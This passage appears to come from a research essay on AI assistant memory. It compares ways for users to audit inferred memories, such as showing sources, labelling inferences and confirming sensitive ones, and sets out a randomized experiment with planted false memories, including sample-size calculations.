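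| Confirmation before saving a sensitive inference | The user can stop an error before it spreads | People may tire of the questions and approve without reading |

Showing sources at the moment of use works well for claim C, the reminder about the user's own blood sugar. A user who gets this reminder unexpectedly wants to know why, and the assistant can show the path from the reminder to claim A and then to m1 and m2. Current products show at most part of that path. The approach works less well when an inferred memory affects an answer without appearing in it, as can happen when the assistant leaves out desserts without saying so.

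Marking inferred memories separately from stated ones requires the least effort. Dash and colleagues' grader placed 23% of memories below "paraphrased/summarized". If a system marked that share as inferred, a user with 1,000 memories could start by checking those 230. The marks would need to be reliable, because users would probably stop checking memories marked as stated. A settings page could then show a short quotation under each inferred memory without requiring a click.

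Asking users to confirm a memory reaches people who never open the settings. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes that systems ask again about health and financial facts that don't fit the user's established patterns. That rule would miss claim A, which fits with a request for low-sugar breakfasts. The system should ask about claim A because it is sensitive and inferred, whether or not it looks unusual.

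The wording also matters, because "Is the meter for you?" is less intrusive than "Do you have diabetes?" and checks the step that went wrong. If the user answers that it is for their father, the system can store the answer as a source record that blocks claim A. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, 7% of memories were sensitive. At that rate, a user who collects 1,000 memories over two years would get about three such questions a month, which most people could probably tolerate, or fewer if the system asked only about inferences.

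People differ in how often they want an assistant to check with them about memories. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of AI companions about memory. One wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while others cared more about inspecting, correcting and deleting what it had stored. None objected to confirmation, but eight interviews can't show how people would feel after being asked many times. Guo and colleagues warn that asking every time would interrupt the conversation. Asking before saving a sensitive inference is a reasonable compromise, since the user answers once.

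### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment requires memories about the participants, including some known to be false. Participants would donate their chat histories and answer a long questionnaire about their lives. A week later, they would review 30 memories drawn from their chats. The questionnaire or the chat log would confirm 24 of these and contradict the other six. Researchers would create the six false memories by choosing real messages and writing a wrong inference from each.

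Three of the planted errors should be ones that people can spot by reading the source, such as an assistant's suggestion recorded as the user's decision. The other three should resemble claim A, where the source makes the error look plausible. Seeing sources might help people correct the first kind but make them worse at correcting the second, so a combined score could hide the most important result.

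The researchers would assign people at random to three versions of the same review page:

- **No sources:** The page shows only the text of each memory.
- **Visible sources:** The relevant messages appear below each memory.
- **Sources on request:** The same messages appear after a click, which also shows how many people open them.

The wording and order of the memories must be identical in every version, and no version should have extra alerts or colors. Participants could keep, correct or delete each memory. The researchers would count wrong memories fixed, wrong memories kept, and correct memories changed or deleted. They would also measure the time per corrected error and ask how much mental effort the task took. Participants would know that the list might contain mistakes, but not how many. Afterwards, the researchers would reveal the planted errors and delete the test copy so that no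 assistant ever used it.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) shows that this kind of study is practical. It assigned students to one of four interfaces and had each review ten solutions to math problems, some with planted errors. The analysis included 125 students. Memories are harder to test than math because researchers have to establish what is true for each participant.

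Suppose people catch 40% of the errors without sources and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. With one planted error per person, 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

Testing more errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because careful people tend to catch several. With three errors of each type and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, each person's three results for a type provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 2.1 independent results. About 80 people in each of the three groups, or 240 in total, are then enough to test each type of error separately.

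The same groups could also be used to detect a rise in mistaken edits to correct memories from 5% to 10%, which takes about 430 independent judgments per group. If 80 people each judge 24 correct memories, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, they provide the equivalent of about 580 independent judgments.

Testing optional sources would require a far larger trial. If 5 in 40 people opened them and those people improved by 15 percentage points, the group average would rise by less than two points. Detecting that would take about 10,800 people per group, with one error per person. A company could run such a trial in its own product, but a university would do better to test visible sources first and use the third group mainly to measure how many people open the sources.

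The researchers should also repeat the review with people acting as auditors, using memories and messages that participants have agreed to share. Auditors don't know the users' lives firsthand, so seeing the sources should help them more than it helps users when the message exposes the error. Auditors are also the people most likely to accept claim A after reading the question about the meter.
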